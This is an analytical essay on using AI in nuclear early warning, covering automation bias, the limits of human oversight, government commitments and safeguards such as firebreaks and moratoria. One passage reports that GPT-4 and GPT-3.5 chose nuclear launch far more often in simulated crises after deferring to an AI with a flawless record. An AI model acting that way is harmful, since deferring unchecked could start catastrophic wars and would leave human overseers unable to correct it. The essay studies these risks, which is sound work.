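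No group received the same assessment from a human adviser. Participants might have followed any adviser after four successes, and the problem would then be trust in advice generally. Other evidence on this is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided whether to cooperate with a player they had judged very unlikely to cooperate in return. Without advice, 6 percent cooperated, compared with 44 percent when an AI encouraged them to. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Soldiers in training, however, seem to treat human and AI advisers much more alike.

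Burga thinks the effect could be smaller or larger in a real crisis. Officials deciding about nuclear war would presumably make more effort than people taking a survey, and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under far more stress, would face thousands of indicators instead of 25, and might have had years of good experience with the machine.

Burga gave the same test to two old language models, with ten runs in each condition. Without AI advice, GPT-4 never launched in the fifth crisis, but after the flawless record it launched in 40 percent of runs. GPT-3.5's launch rate rose from zero to 90 percent. If newer models behave at all similarly, an AI critic should examine a warning before it sees the main system's conclusion.

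### What West Point cadets did

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many US Army officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

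Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials in the analysis, and the public did so in 9 percent. These totals include trials where the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The cadets' 516 trials appear to include every easier round with AI advice, and the advice would have been correct in about half of them. The 229 supposed rejections would then make up almost nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly,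 so in many of these trials they probably just kept an answer that already agreed with the AI.

The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more persuasive. The cadets also considered how well tested an adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to either group.

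Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. Members of the public got 52 percent right in the practice round, barely better than chance. The difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets may also have been trying harder. They took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, though Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task had not changed.

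The main limitation for nuclear warning is that Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds in which participants could check the answer by eye. They left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden. That was a reasonable way to measure automation bias, since nobody could have verified the advice in those rounds. But an officer with a faint heat signature and twelve minutes is in much the same position as a participant in the omitted rounds. The study shows that cadets are fairly good at catching machine mistakes they can see, but not how they would respond to advice they have no way to check.

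### When people reject a correct machine

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of algorithm aversion. They say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

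The Navy's investigation suggests that some of the crew may have misread the display under stress, rather than decided to distrust it. The system's data showed the airliner climbing, while some of the crew reported that it was descending. Either way, the ship had correct information and the crew acted on a false belief, so a rule that human judgment should prevail would not have saved the passengers.

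In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although the operators had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

Algorithm aversion arises partly because people expect machines to be perfect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) explains that this expectation leads people to give each error a lot of weight, so they often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes cases where clinicians' trust collapsed after an error even though the system was performing as well as expected.

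An officer in a warning centre who happened to see two of a machine's errors might easily never trust it again, even if it made far fewer errors than the officers did. After seeing the AI fail once, Burga's participants sensibly ignored its next warning, which was also unreasonable. The experiment did not test whether they would have ignored a correct warning too.

The same people can trust an AI too much on one occasion and too little on another. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where former military advisers, behavioural scientists and others played through a nuclear crisis with AI tools. Participants tended to trust the AI when it supported what they already thought and dismiss it when it didn't. A workshop can only suggest such a pattern, not measure it. But if the pattern holds in real crises, a very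 accurate machine would mostly make leaders more confident in what they already believed, as the KGB's field reports did in Moscow.

### Blame and orders to trust

Officers also have to consider what their superiors will say afterwards. Amoroso and colleagues argue that anyone who overrides a system's recommendation can expect personal blame if the override goes wrong, whereas someone who follows a bad recommendation can blame the AI. They offer no measurements from warning centres, but their argument fits Albright's finding that bail judges became more lenient when an algorithm recommended leniency. Psychologists have also found that people tend to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act, so overriding a machine may attract more blame than letting its answer stand.

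Suppose an officer expects nine times as much blame for wrongly overriding the machine as for wrongly following it. An officer who cared only about blame would then override it only when at least 90 percent sure that it was wrong. But if launching on a false alarm is 20 times as bad as failing to launch under a real attack, as assumed earlier, commanders should want the officer to advise against launching whenever the chance of a false alarm is above 4.8 percent. That chance was 8.3 percent when the officer and the machine disagreed, so the officer ought to object, despite having a strong personal reason to keep quiet.

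Fear of blame might also discourage deference, since nobody wants to have helped start a nuclear war by mistake. It would probably encourage deference most at the lower levels, where officers decide only whether to pass a warning on. Each officer can assume that someone more senior will examine it. By the time the warning reaches the president, several people may have endorsed the machine's figure without any of them testing it. This is an inference from how such organisations work, and there is no public record of it happening with an AI system.

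Small inconveniences add to the pressure to defer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. In a warning centre, accepting the machine's assessment might take one click, while disputing it might mean telephoning three radar sites and explaining the objection to a general. Rank also makes it harder to object. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop said that hierarchical cultures can silence dissent, and that confident speakers often influenced decisions more than the data did.

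Sometimes the organisation orders people to trust the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from aircraft carriers. The aircraft's computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and pilots who try to correct it make a crash more likely. The flight manual therefore tells them to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching the launch closely.

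This documented procedure seems reasonable, because the task is narrow and the Navy can test the computer on many real launches. A similar rule for nuclear warning would rest on much weaker evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that organisations as well as individuals can favour a system's output over contradictory information. If a manual told officers to trust a warning system more than its accuracy justified, an officer who obeyed might have no personal bias. Whoever wrote the manual would have made the mistake, and training the officer to be more sceptical would not correct it.

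### Quotas and speed

The best-known allegations that an organisation pushed people to approve a machine's output concern Israel's war in Gaza. In 2023 and 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using AI systems, including Gospel and Lavender, to generate lists of bombing targets. According to the magazines' anonymous military sources, whose accounts Amoroso and colleagues summarise, target production had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source compared the work to a factory. Another said reviewers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target that Lavender had marked, mainly to make sure the target was a man, although the system was known to be wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

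Other researchers dispute parts of this account or what it shows. Kahn and colleagues, citing later *Washington Post* reporting, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Jovchevski and colleagues take the reports of hurried approval more seriously, but argue that reviewers without enough time to verify a target were not showing automation bias. They would call such approvals wrongful use of the system, or malicious misuse.

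The disagreement matters because the remedy depends on whether the problem lies with reviewers or commanders. Training might help reviewers who trust a machine too readily, but it would do little if commanders had knowingly accepted a 10 percent error rate or had rewarded quick approvals. The reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, so they are better evidence that such pressure is possible than of exactly how the Israeli system worked.

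Amoroso and colleagues distinguish this time pressure, which commanders create by demanding more output, from the pressure that missile flight times impose on nuclear warning. A warning centre has no targets to produce, so its commanders have no reason to set that kind of quota. But they could still add some time pressure. In its request for warning software, the Pentagon asks for results within seconds. Once an alert appears that quickly, an officer who takes four minutes to assess it may look slow, even if the officer used to take seven.

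Some experiments have found that people rely more on automation under time pressure, and others that they rely less, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of automation bias in pathology. In its experiment with 28 pathology experts, time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates more often, but when they abandoned one under pressure, their answers were considerably further from the truth. If warning officers behaved the same way, a short deadline would make their mistakes worse but not more frequent.

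### Loss of skill

Officers who rarely judge alerts themselves may become worse at it. There is good evidence for this in other fields. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites aviation research showing that automation weakened operators' skills through disuse and left them to monitor the machine, which people do poorly. It also cites a study in which students who used generative AI did better in practice sessions, which hid how little they had learned. In exams without AI, they scored 17 percent worse than other students.

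Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from never having the chance to develop it. The second may be the bigger danger in a warning centre. Experienced officers would still remember how they judged alerts before they had the machine, but their successors would have learned the job by watching its answers. Officers build their skill through exercises and routine events such as missile tests and sensor faults, and assessing those routine events is also the easiest work to hand over to a machine.

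If officers lose skill, deference that was once unwarranted could become justified. In the earlier example, an officer who was right 90 percent of the time could justify refusing to act on the machine's warning. If the officer's accuracy fell to 80 percent, the chance of an attack when the machine warned of one and the officer disagreed would rise from 91.7 to 96.1 percent, which is above the threshold for acting. The officer's objection stops justifying a refusal once accuracy drops below about 83 percent.

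Officers who defer to an AI system could lose practice and become less accurate. Their low accuracy would then be a good argument for deferring to the system, even though it had not improved. An organisation that compared the two at that point might reasonably conclude that its officers were no longer worth consulting. Nobody has shown this happening to nuclear warning officers, and regular exercises might prevent it, but the individual steps are well supported in other settings.

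### Fear of a faster rival

Armed forces already use AI to speed up conventional targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a system called Maven, matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. Russia and China are also experimenting with AI in their command structures. Kahn and colleagues suggest that officers who feel they need to act quickly may delegate decisions to systems they know make mistakes.

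The same fear might affect nuclear warning, but this is only an inference, and the argument for speed is weaker there. A missile takes the same time to arrive whether the enemy spent five seconds or five days deciding to launch it. A faster rival is more worrying before any launch, when each side is deciding whether to disperse its bombers or raise its alert level. If one government thought the other's AI would recognise an advantage and act on it within minutes, it might stop waiting for its analysts to check its own AI's conclusions.

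The fear could have this effect even if it were mistaken. Each government can see that the other has bought faster software. It cannot easily see whether the other side's officers still check the results, so a cautious planner would probably assume that they don't.

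## What human control can mean when the officer cannot check

Governments have tried to calm fears about automated nuclear forces by promising that humans will stay in control of them. What that promise requires depends on what counts as control. Lawyers and diplomats often speak of "meaningful human control", a standard for when humans truly make the decision to use force. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that writers added "meaningful" because putting a person in charge of a very fast machine does not guarantee that the person can do anything useful. The term remains vague and contested in law.

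One case shows how the main accounts of human control differ. An AI system reports a 94 percent chance that missiles are on their way. The duty officer cannot check this before a decision is due, but knows that the system has been right more often than the officers have. The officer accepts the figure and tells the commanders that confidence is high. They pass the warning on, and the president orders a launch, with everyone having followed the rules.

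### Control as authority to give the order

On the simplest account, humans control nuclear weapons if a human has to give the order. The case easily meets this standard, since the officer could have refused to endorse the warning and the president could have decided to wait.

The advantages of this account are that the rule is short, engineers can build it into equipment, and it prevents a software fault from launching missiles by itself. It also lets a president refuse for reasons outside any machine's analysis. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on both subjects, argues that removing the president would add a lot of risk for very little benefit, since the only drawback of keeping a human decision is "a very stressful few minutes".

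A person can have authority and still make no difference. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that someone may be present and able to act but lack the information or options needed to influence what matters. They borrow the example of a person whose whole job is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. The officer in the case did a little more by considering the machine's record. But the record would have been the same on a night when the machine was wrong, so the officer would have accepted a false warning just as readily.

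### Control as understanding the grounds

Amoroso and colleagues set a higher standard, adapted from the International Committee of the Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons. They want decision-makers to be able to assess whether a system's inferences are true, form an informed judgment about its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and reject bad advice. The officer cannot meet the first requirement, because nobody in the warning centre can assess the inference in time.

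Amoroso and colleagues think people have three jobs when machines help them use force: catching the machine's failures, answering for what happens, and exercising moral judgment. In the case, the officer and the president can still answer for the outcome, and the president can still make a moral choice, but neither can catch a mistaken warning. Amoroso and colleagues call this sort of arrangement a "procedural façade of control".

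Taken strictly, their standard seems too demanding. No president could retrace how an infrared satellite's software separates a rocket plume from glare, or how a colonel weighs a doubtful report. If control requires retracing those steps, presidents lacked it long before anyone proposed using AI. Pilots also fly through cloud on instruments whose readings they cannot check by looking outside, and few people would say the pilots have lost control of the aircraft.

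A weaker standard of human control would require the officer to understand what the machine has been tested on and how it tends to fail. Whether an officer can meet this standard depends on the kind of claim being assessed. Missile tests can validate the machine's identification of missiles but not its judgments about a foreign leader's intentions.

The 94 percent figure in the case combines both kinds of claim. Engineers could have the machine report two figures, one based on the sensors alone and one based on everything. If the sensors alone gave 20 percent, the officer would know that most of the confidence came from the part of the assessment that nobody had been able to validate.

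### Control as responsiveness and responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put less weight on the last person to see the warning. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, under which people are morally responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to a whole arrangement of people, software and procedures, and set two conditions for human control.

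The first, which they call tracking, requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. For the facts, they borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A warning system passes if, across a wide range of circumstances, it would report an attack whenever there was one and would not report one otherwise.

A good record may not show this, because a system can be right for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia program was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background.

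The condition about reasons is easier to overlook. Suppose leaders used to think that launching on a false alarm was 20 times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, and now think it is 100 times as bad. The probability of attack needed to justify a launch then rises from about 95 to 99 percent. If engineers have fixed the threshold for the label "attack" at 90 percent and everyone downstream reacts to the label, the leaders' change of mind will have no effect, so the arrangement fails to track their reasons.

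The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. That person does not have to be the duty officer. A drunk driver who cannot control the car is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a commander who installs a machine knowing its error rate is responsible for a false alarm years later.

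Pilots are a closer comparison, because in split-second emergencies they defer by default to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that pilots should find out beforehand, or have others find out for them, whether such a system will let them do what they ought to do, which means that most of the control happens before the emergency.

In the case of the 94 percent warning, there may be nobody who meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a machine's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. They call the result a responsibility gap. In a warning centre, the engineers might know that nobody has tested the system on a real nuclear attack, while the officers expect to answer for the warning but think the system's peacetime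 record also applies in a crisis.

This account suits an uncheckable warning better than the other two because it requires things that people can do in peacetime, such as testing the machine, deciding how bad each kind of error would be and naming who will answer for the machine. It does not solve the problem, though, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. Neither a general's signature nor any available test could demonstrate that for judgments about a leader's decision to start a nuclear war.

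A policy can also meet both conditions and still be a bad one. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under human control. They would presumably say the same of a government that knowingly accepted a high risk of accidental nuclear war.

### Whether the decision stays political

In the same ChinaTalk discussion as McGuire, the host, Jordan Schneider, said that self-driving cars already drove better than people and that AI would probably come to analyse intelligence better than a sleep-deprived 25-year-old. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, called this "probably right" but said that using nuclear weapons is "inherently a political decision". He said a president has to consider whether people in the other country would fight on and how the decision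 would play out at home and abroad, and has to draw on their own experience. If cold analysis were enough, Vaddi said, governments could have handed a nuclear war plan to a computer long ago.

Vaddi is right that accuracy cannot settle the whole question. With a perfect warning system, the president would know that missiles were coming but would still have to decide whether to kill millions of people in response. In the earlier calculation of when to act, failing to respond to a real attack counts as a loss. A president who believed that retaliation would only add to the dead might see no loss in holding back. In that case, even certainty of an attack would not justify a launch, and no forecasting record could show that the president was mistaken.

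A machine's assessment may leave the president little to decide. Suppose a president has settled on the 20-to-1 ratio, so that only a probability above 95.2 percent justifies launching. The president then waits if the machine reports 94 percent and launches if it reports 96 percent. The president's values are the same in both cases, so the decision to launch depends on a difference of two percentage points that nobody can check.

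The response options may also come from a machine. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders under pressure will get algorithm-generated menus of responses that leave out the more creative solutions people might have thought of. A president with six minutes to decide is unlikely to add an option that isn't listed.

The time available therefore partly determines how political the decision remains. A president who must launch within minutes or lose the land-based missiles has two main options, and the warning largely determines which looks better. A president who can wait a day could call the other leader, consult allies or look for a response short of nuclear war.

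Vaddi's argument holds only until AI agents can deal with the politics. A machine might become good at predicting how foreign governments and voters would react. The president would still have to choose which outcome to prefer, but might be relying on predictions that nobody had been able to check.

### What governments have promised

Some public commitments cover the analysis that leads to a decision, while others cover only the decision. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects most of the wording in the table below.

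| Commitment | What it promises | Reaches warning analysis? | Reaches the launch order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | No | Yes |
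| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgment "in the field of nuclear weapons" | Possibly | Yes, by implication |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, in a US official's account | A human involved before any "major military operation" | No | Yes |

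The American commitment covers the duty officer's work because it includes the word "informing". Britain and France joined the United States in a similarly worded commitment in August 2022. But the American commitment is only to keep a human "in the loop", which the Pentagon defined in 2012 for weapons, to mean that a human operator had to select and authorise the targets. There is no agreed equivalent for analysing a warning. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states have yet to specify which actions that inform a nuclear decision must remain under human control.

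The officer who accepted the 94 percent would therefore probably satisfy even the broadest American promise, since a person was involved at every step. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that excessive deference can turn a human who makes the final decision into one who only watches the machine make it, and nothing in the promise's wording would reveal that change.

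The sentence may have received little study. McGuire recalls suggesting a commitment on AI and nuclear decisions in mid-2021 and getting puzzled reactions from Defense Department officials. McGuire thinks it got into the review almost because those officials had more pressing concerns. Vaddi says the sentence appeared in a paragraph about unintended escalation, so its drafters may have been thinking mainly of accidental launches.

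The defence authorisation act covers only what happens after the president decides. Vaddi thinks "positive human actions" might require more than the president's order, such as a deliberate step by each commander who carries it out. If so, the law would involve more people in carrying out a launch order, but it would not add anyone to check the sensor warnings before they reach the president. Vaddi also says Congress encouraged using AI to combine sensor and intelligence data, while telling the Pentagon to make sure this did not create new risks.

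The statement by Biden and Xi is narrower still. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions the decision to use nuclear weapons but not warning. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, but considers it a success that both countries included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting.

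After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons, but it requires only human involvement, which is weaker than human control. A president who launched on an unchecked AI warning would meet that requirement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

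Russia's wording is broad enough to include warning but names no particular task. Russia also opposes using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because it has no clear definition in international law. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces as saying in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which offers some reassurance about the present but does not rule out doing so later.

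Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promises. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating retaliation, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Su and colleagues report a different objection from closed meetings. Officials from some countries without nuclear weapons fear that insisting on human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

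McGuire defends leaving early warning out of the promise of human control. He argues that a rule of "no AI in NC3" would be "profoundly wrong" because AI will greatly improve early warning and the danger lies in the decision to use the weapons. If machines prove more accurate, there is a good case for using them. But a promise about who gives the order protects only against a machine that launches on its own, not against a president who launches because a machine was wrong.

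### Limiting what a warning can set off

Even if the officer cannot check the machine, commanders can limit how much depends on its assessments. One rule would let it lower an alarm but never raise one, so it could not start a nuclear crisis by itself. Officers would judge the sensor data as they do now, and the machine could only provide reasons to think a warning was false.

A machine that could only lower alarms could not warn of an attack the officers had missed. Suppose, as before, that officers recognise 90 percent of real attacks, the machine recognises 99 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Of 1,000 real attacks, the officers would raise the alarm for 900, and the machine would wrongly lower nine of those alarms. The warning centre would then miss 109 attacks, compared with ten if it followed the machine. As with an AI critic, an enemy would also want the machine to dismiss a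 true alarm.

Officers would draw conclusions even from a machine that was allowed only to downgrade alarms, because they would see which alarms it left unchanged. If it downgraded 99 percent of false alarms and only 1 percent of true ones, leaving an alarm unchanged would raise the odds of a real attack by a factor of 99, exactly as if the machine had been free to confirm the alarm. A rule could forbid officers to treat an unchanged alarm as confirmed, but it could not stop them from noticing that the machine had left it unchanged. The restriction on the machine would still prevent it from starting an alert, but once an alert had begun, officers would depend on the machine almost as much as they would without the restriction.

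Another rule would let the machine's warnings trigger only steps that people can undo. A warning might be enough by itself to wake the president, call in more staff or send bomber crews to their aircraft, but a launch would need evidence from another source. Under this rule, a false alarm would usually cause a minor disruption instead of a war. Kimball proposes that nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

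Even a precaution that can be undone, such as dispersing bombers, could alarm the other side. Suppose each country's machine initially estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance of attack and doubles the odds whenever the other side takes a new precaution. After eight precautions by each side, both estimates would be about 20 percent, although neither government had decided to attack. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what each precaution means. Su and colleagues suggest drawing on the Soviet-American agreements of 1972 and 1989 on incidents at sea and other dangerous military activities.

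This rule is a problem for supporters of launch under attack because a launch cannot be reversed once the missile is in flight. If the machine's warning cannot justify launching and other evidence comes too late, the president will have to wait for the warheads to land. The rule would then end the option of prompt launch without anyone having openly decided to end it.

### A separate sensor and sceptical officers

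Another option is the separate radar suggested earlier, whose crew would report without seeing the machine's output. A single reading from it could matter a great deal. Suppose the machine's 94 percent uses no data from this radar, which finds 95 percent of missiles above its horizon and reports a false object in 1 percent of empty patches of sky. If the crew looks in the right place and finds nothing, the probability of an attack falls to about 44 percent. If they find an object, it rises to 99.9 percent. (This assumes that the radar's errors have nothing to do with the machine's.)

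Keeping a radar separate would sacrifice some accuracy and require separate software and communications. The armed forces would also have to keep the machine's answer from the radar crew, which would be hard if everyone joined the same conference call. Timing is still the most serious weakness, because a missile may stay below the radar's horizon until it is too late. An enemy who knew which radar was separate might jam it first, and officers could then take the lack of detections as evidence that no missiles were coming.

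Training is cheaper than a new sensor chain. Commanders could stage failures in exercises so that officers see the AI make mistakes before they have to use it in a crisis. In the simulated North Korean crises described earlier, people who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to follow its bad advice later. Amoroso and colleagues want training to produce "reflective skepticism" as well as familiarity with procedures. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing operators in conditions close to real ones, for example when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.

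However, a sceptical officer still cannot tell which warnings are wrong. Frequent staged failures could even make officers' decisions worse. Suppose the machine is wrong in one exercise out of four but in only one real alert out of 100. An officer who is right 90 percent of the time and judges the machine by the exercises would think that, when the two disagree, the machine is right only 25 percent of the time. In real alerts the figure is 91.7 percent, as in the earlier example, so the officer would override the machine far too often.

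Exercises would work better if instructors told officers the machine's real error rate and used staged failures to teach the signs of particular faults, such as a blinded satellite or a duplicated report. This would prepare officers for mistakes they can catch, but it would do little to help them recognize a mistaken warning that shows no sign of error.

### A moratorium

Governments could instead agree to keep this kind of AI out of nuclear warning for some years, so that officers would not have to accept or reject a judgment they cannot check. Meanwhile, researchers could run the AI, record its answers without showing them to anyone on duty, and learn how it performs on alerts that nobody designed as a test.

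If the machine is better, a moratorium would preserve mistakes that the machine could have prevented. In the earlier example, the officers made 900 more mistakes than the machine over 10,000 alerts. Some of those would be false alarms, which endanger both sides. Americans and Russians each have good reason to want the other's warning to be accurate, so a ban on better warning could leave everybody less safe. But this objection holds only if the machine has been shown to be better in a crisis, and a moratorium would provide time to find out whether it is.

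A moratorium would be difficult to enforce because satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software a warning centre runs. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and Vaddi says countries keep their military uses of AI secret. The parties would also have to agree on what to ban, since rule-based software already helps to combine warning data. A narrower moratorium might ban only machine judgments about an adversary's intentions, which are the hardest to test, and allow software that identifies missiles.

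Su and colleagues think blanket bans are unlikely because states want whatever advantage AI offers. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how far apart the two leaders were in November, though they had agreed to set up a channel for talks, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A more modest start would be Kimball's proposal that armed forces report regularly on their nuclear uses of AI and accept independent audits. This would not stop anyone from using AI, but it might reveal whether officers could still question its assessments.

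### Giving up launch under attack

Waiting can show whether missiles are really coming, but only if a country's forces and plans allow the president to wait. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* welcomes the 2022 review's statement that American forces "are postured to withstand an initial attack", because it means the president need not launch before the missiles land. But it criticises a force posture that could still leave the president with ten minutes to decide. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation altogether.

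If the government gave up launch under attack, the officer would still accept the 94 percent figure, and the government would respond by moving the president to safety, alerting its forces and perhaps telling people to take shelter. Within half an hour, everyone would know whether the warning was correct. A false alarm would frighten people, and some might be hurt in the panic, but it would not start a nuclear war unless alerting the forces provoked one.

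If leaders waited until a warhead from a submarine landed, they would know that there had been an attack but might not know which country had launched it. They might again have to rely on a machine's inference, but they would have hours or days to test it.

Defenders of prompt launch have a serious case. They can argue that it deters a first strike on the silos and that keeping the option does not oblige a president to use it. A country that planned to respond later might be unable to respond at all, because the attack could kill the president or cut the links to the surviving forces. If prompt launch makes a deliberate attack less likely, it could save more lives than it risks through false alarms.

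Defenders can also point to other countries. Su and colleagues report American claims that China may be moving towards launching on warning, and quote a retired Chinese officer who said that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Some analysts think India is developing a similar ability. States seem to be holding on to such postures more firmly, despite long-standing expert criticism.

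AI could strengthen the defenders' case in two ways. A more accurate machine would make false alarms rarer, which would reduce the main risk of launching promptly. AI might also help an enemy find submarines, the forces that make it safest to wait. McGuire is "profoundly worried" about this and doubts that anyone can count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think AI is close to exposing submarines, but says even a 10 percent increase in the risk to them might change how the United States deploys its forces. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even searches by an AI far more capable than people.

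The argument from accuracy is the weaker of the two, because it works only if the machine is accurate in the crises where leaders would rely on it. A record of routine alerts cannot show that. The fear of losing contact with the surviving forces is a good reason to invest in communications that would survive an attack. McGuire says the United States already has backup arrangements in case an attack kills its leaders. As for deterrence, an enemy that destroyed every silo would still face the missiles on submarines at sea, as long as it could not find the submarines.

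The case for waiting therefore looks stronger for a country with well-hidden submarines, although nobody can measure how much prompt launch adds to deterrence. A country whose forces could not survive a first strike would risk much more by waiting. If AI makes submarines easier to find, more governments could be in that position. They would then feel the most pressure to launch on a warning while machines were producing more of the warnings.
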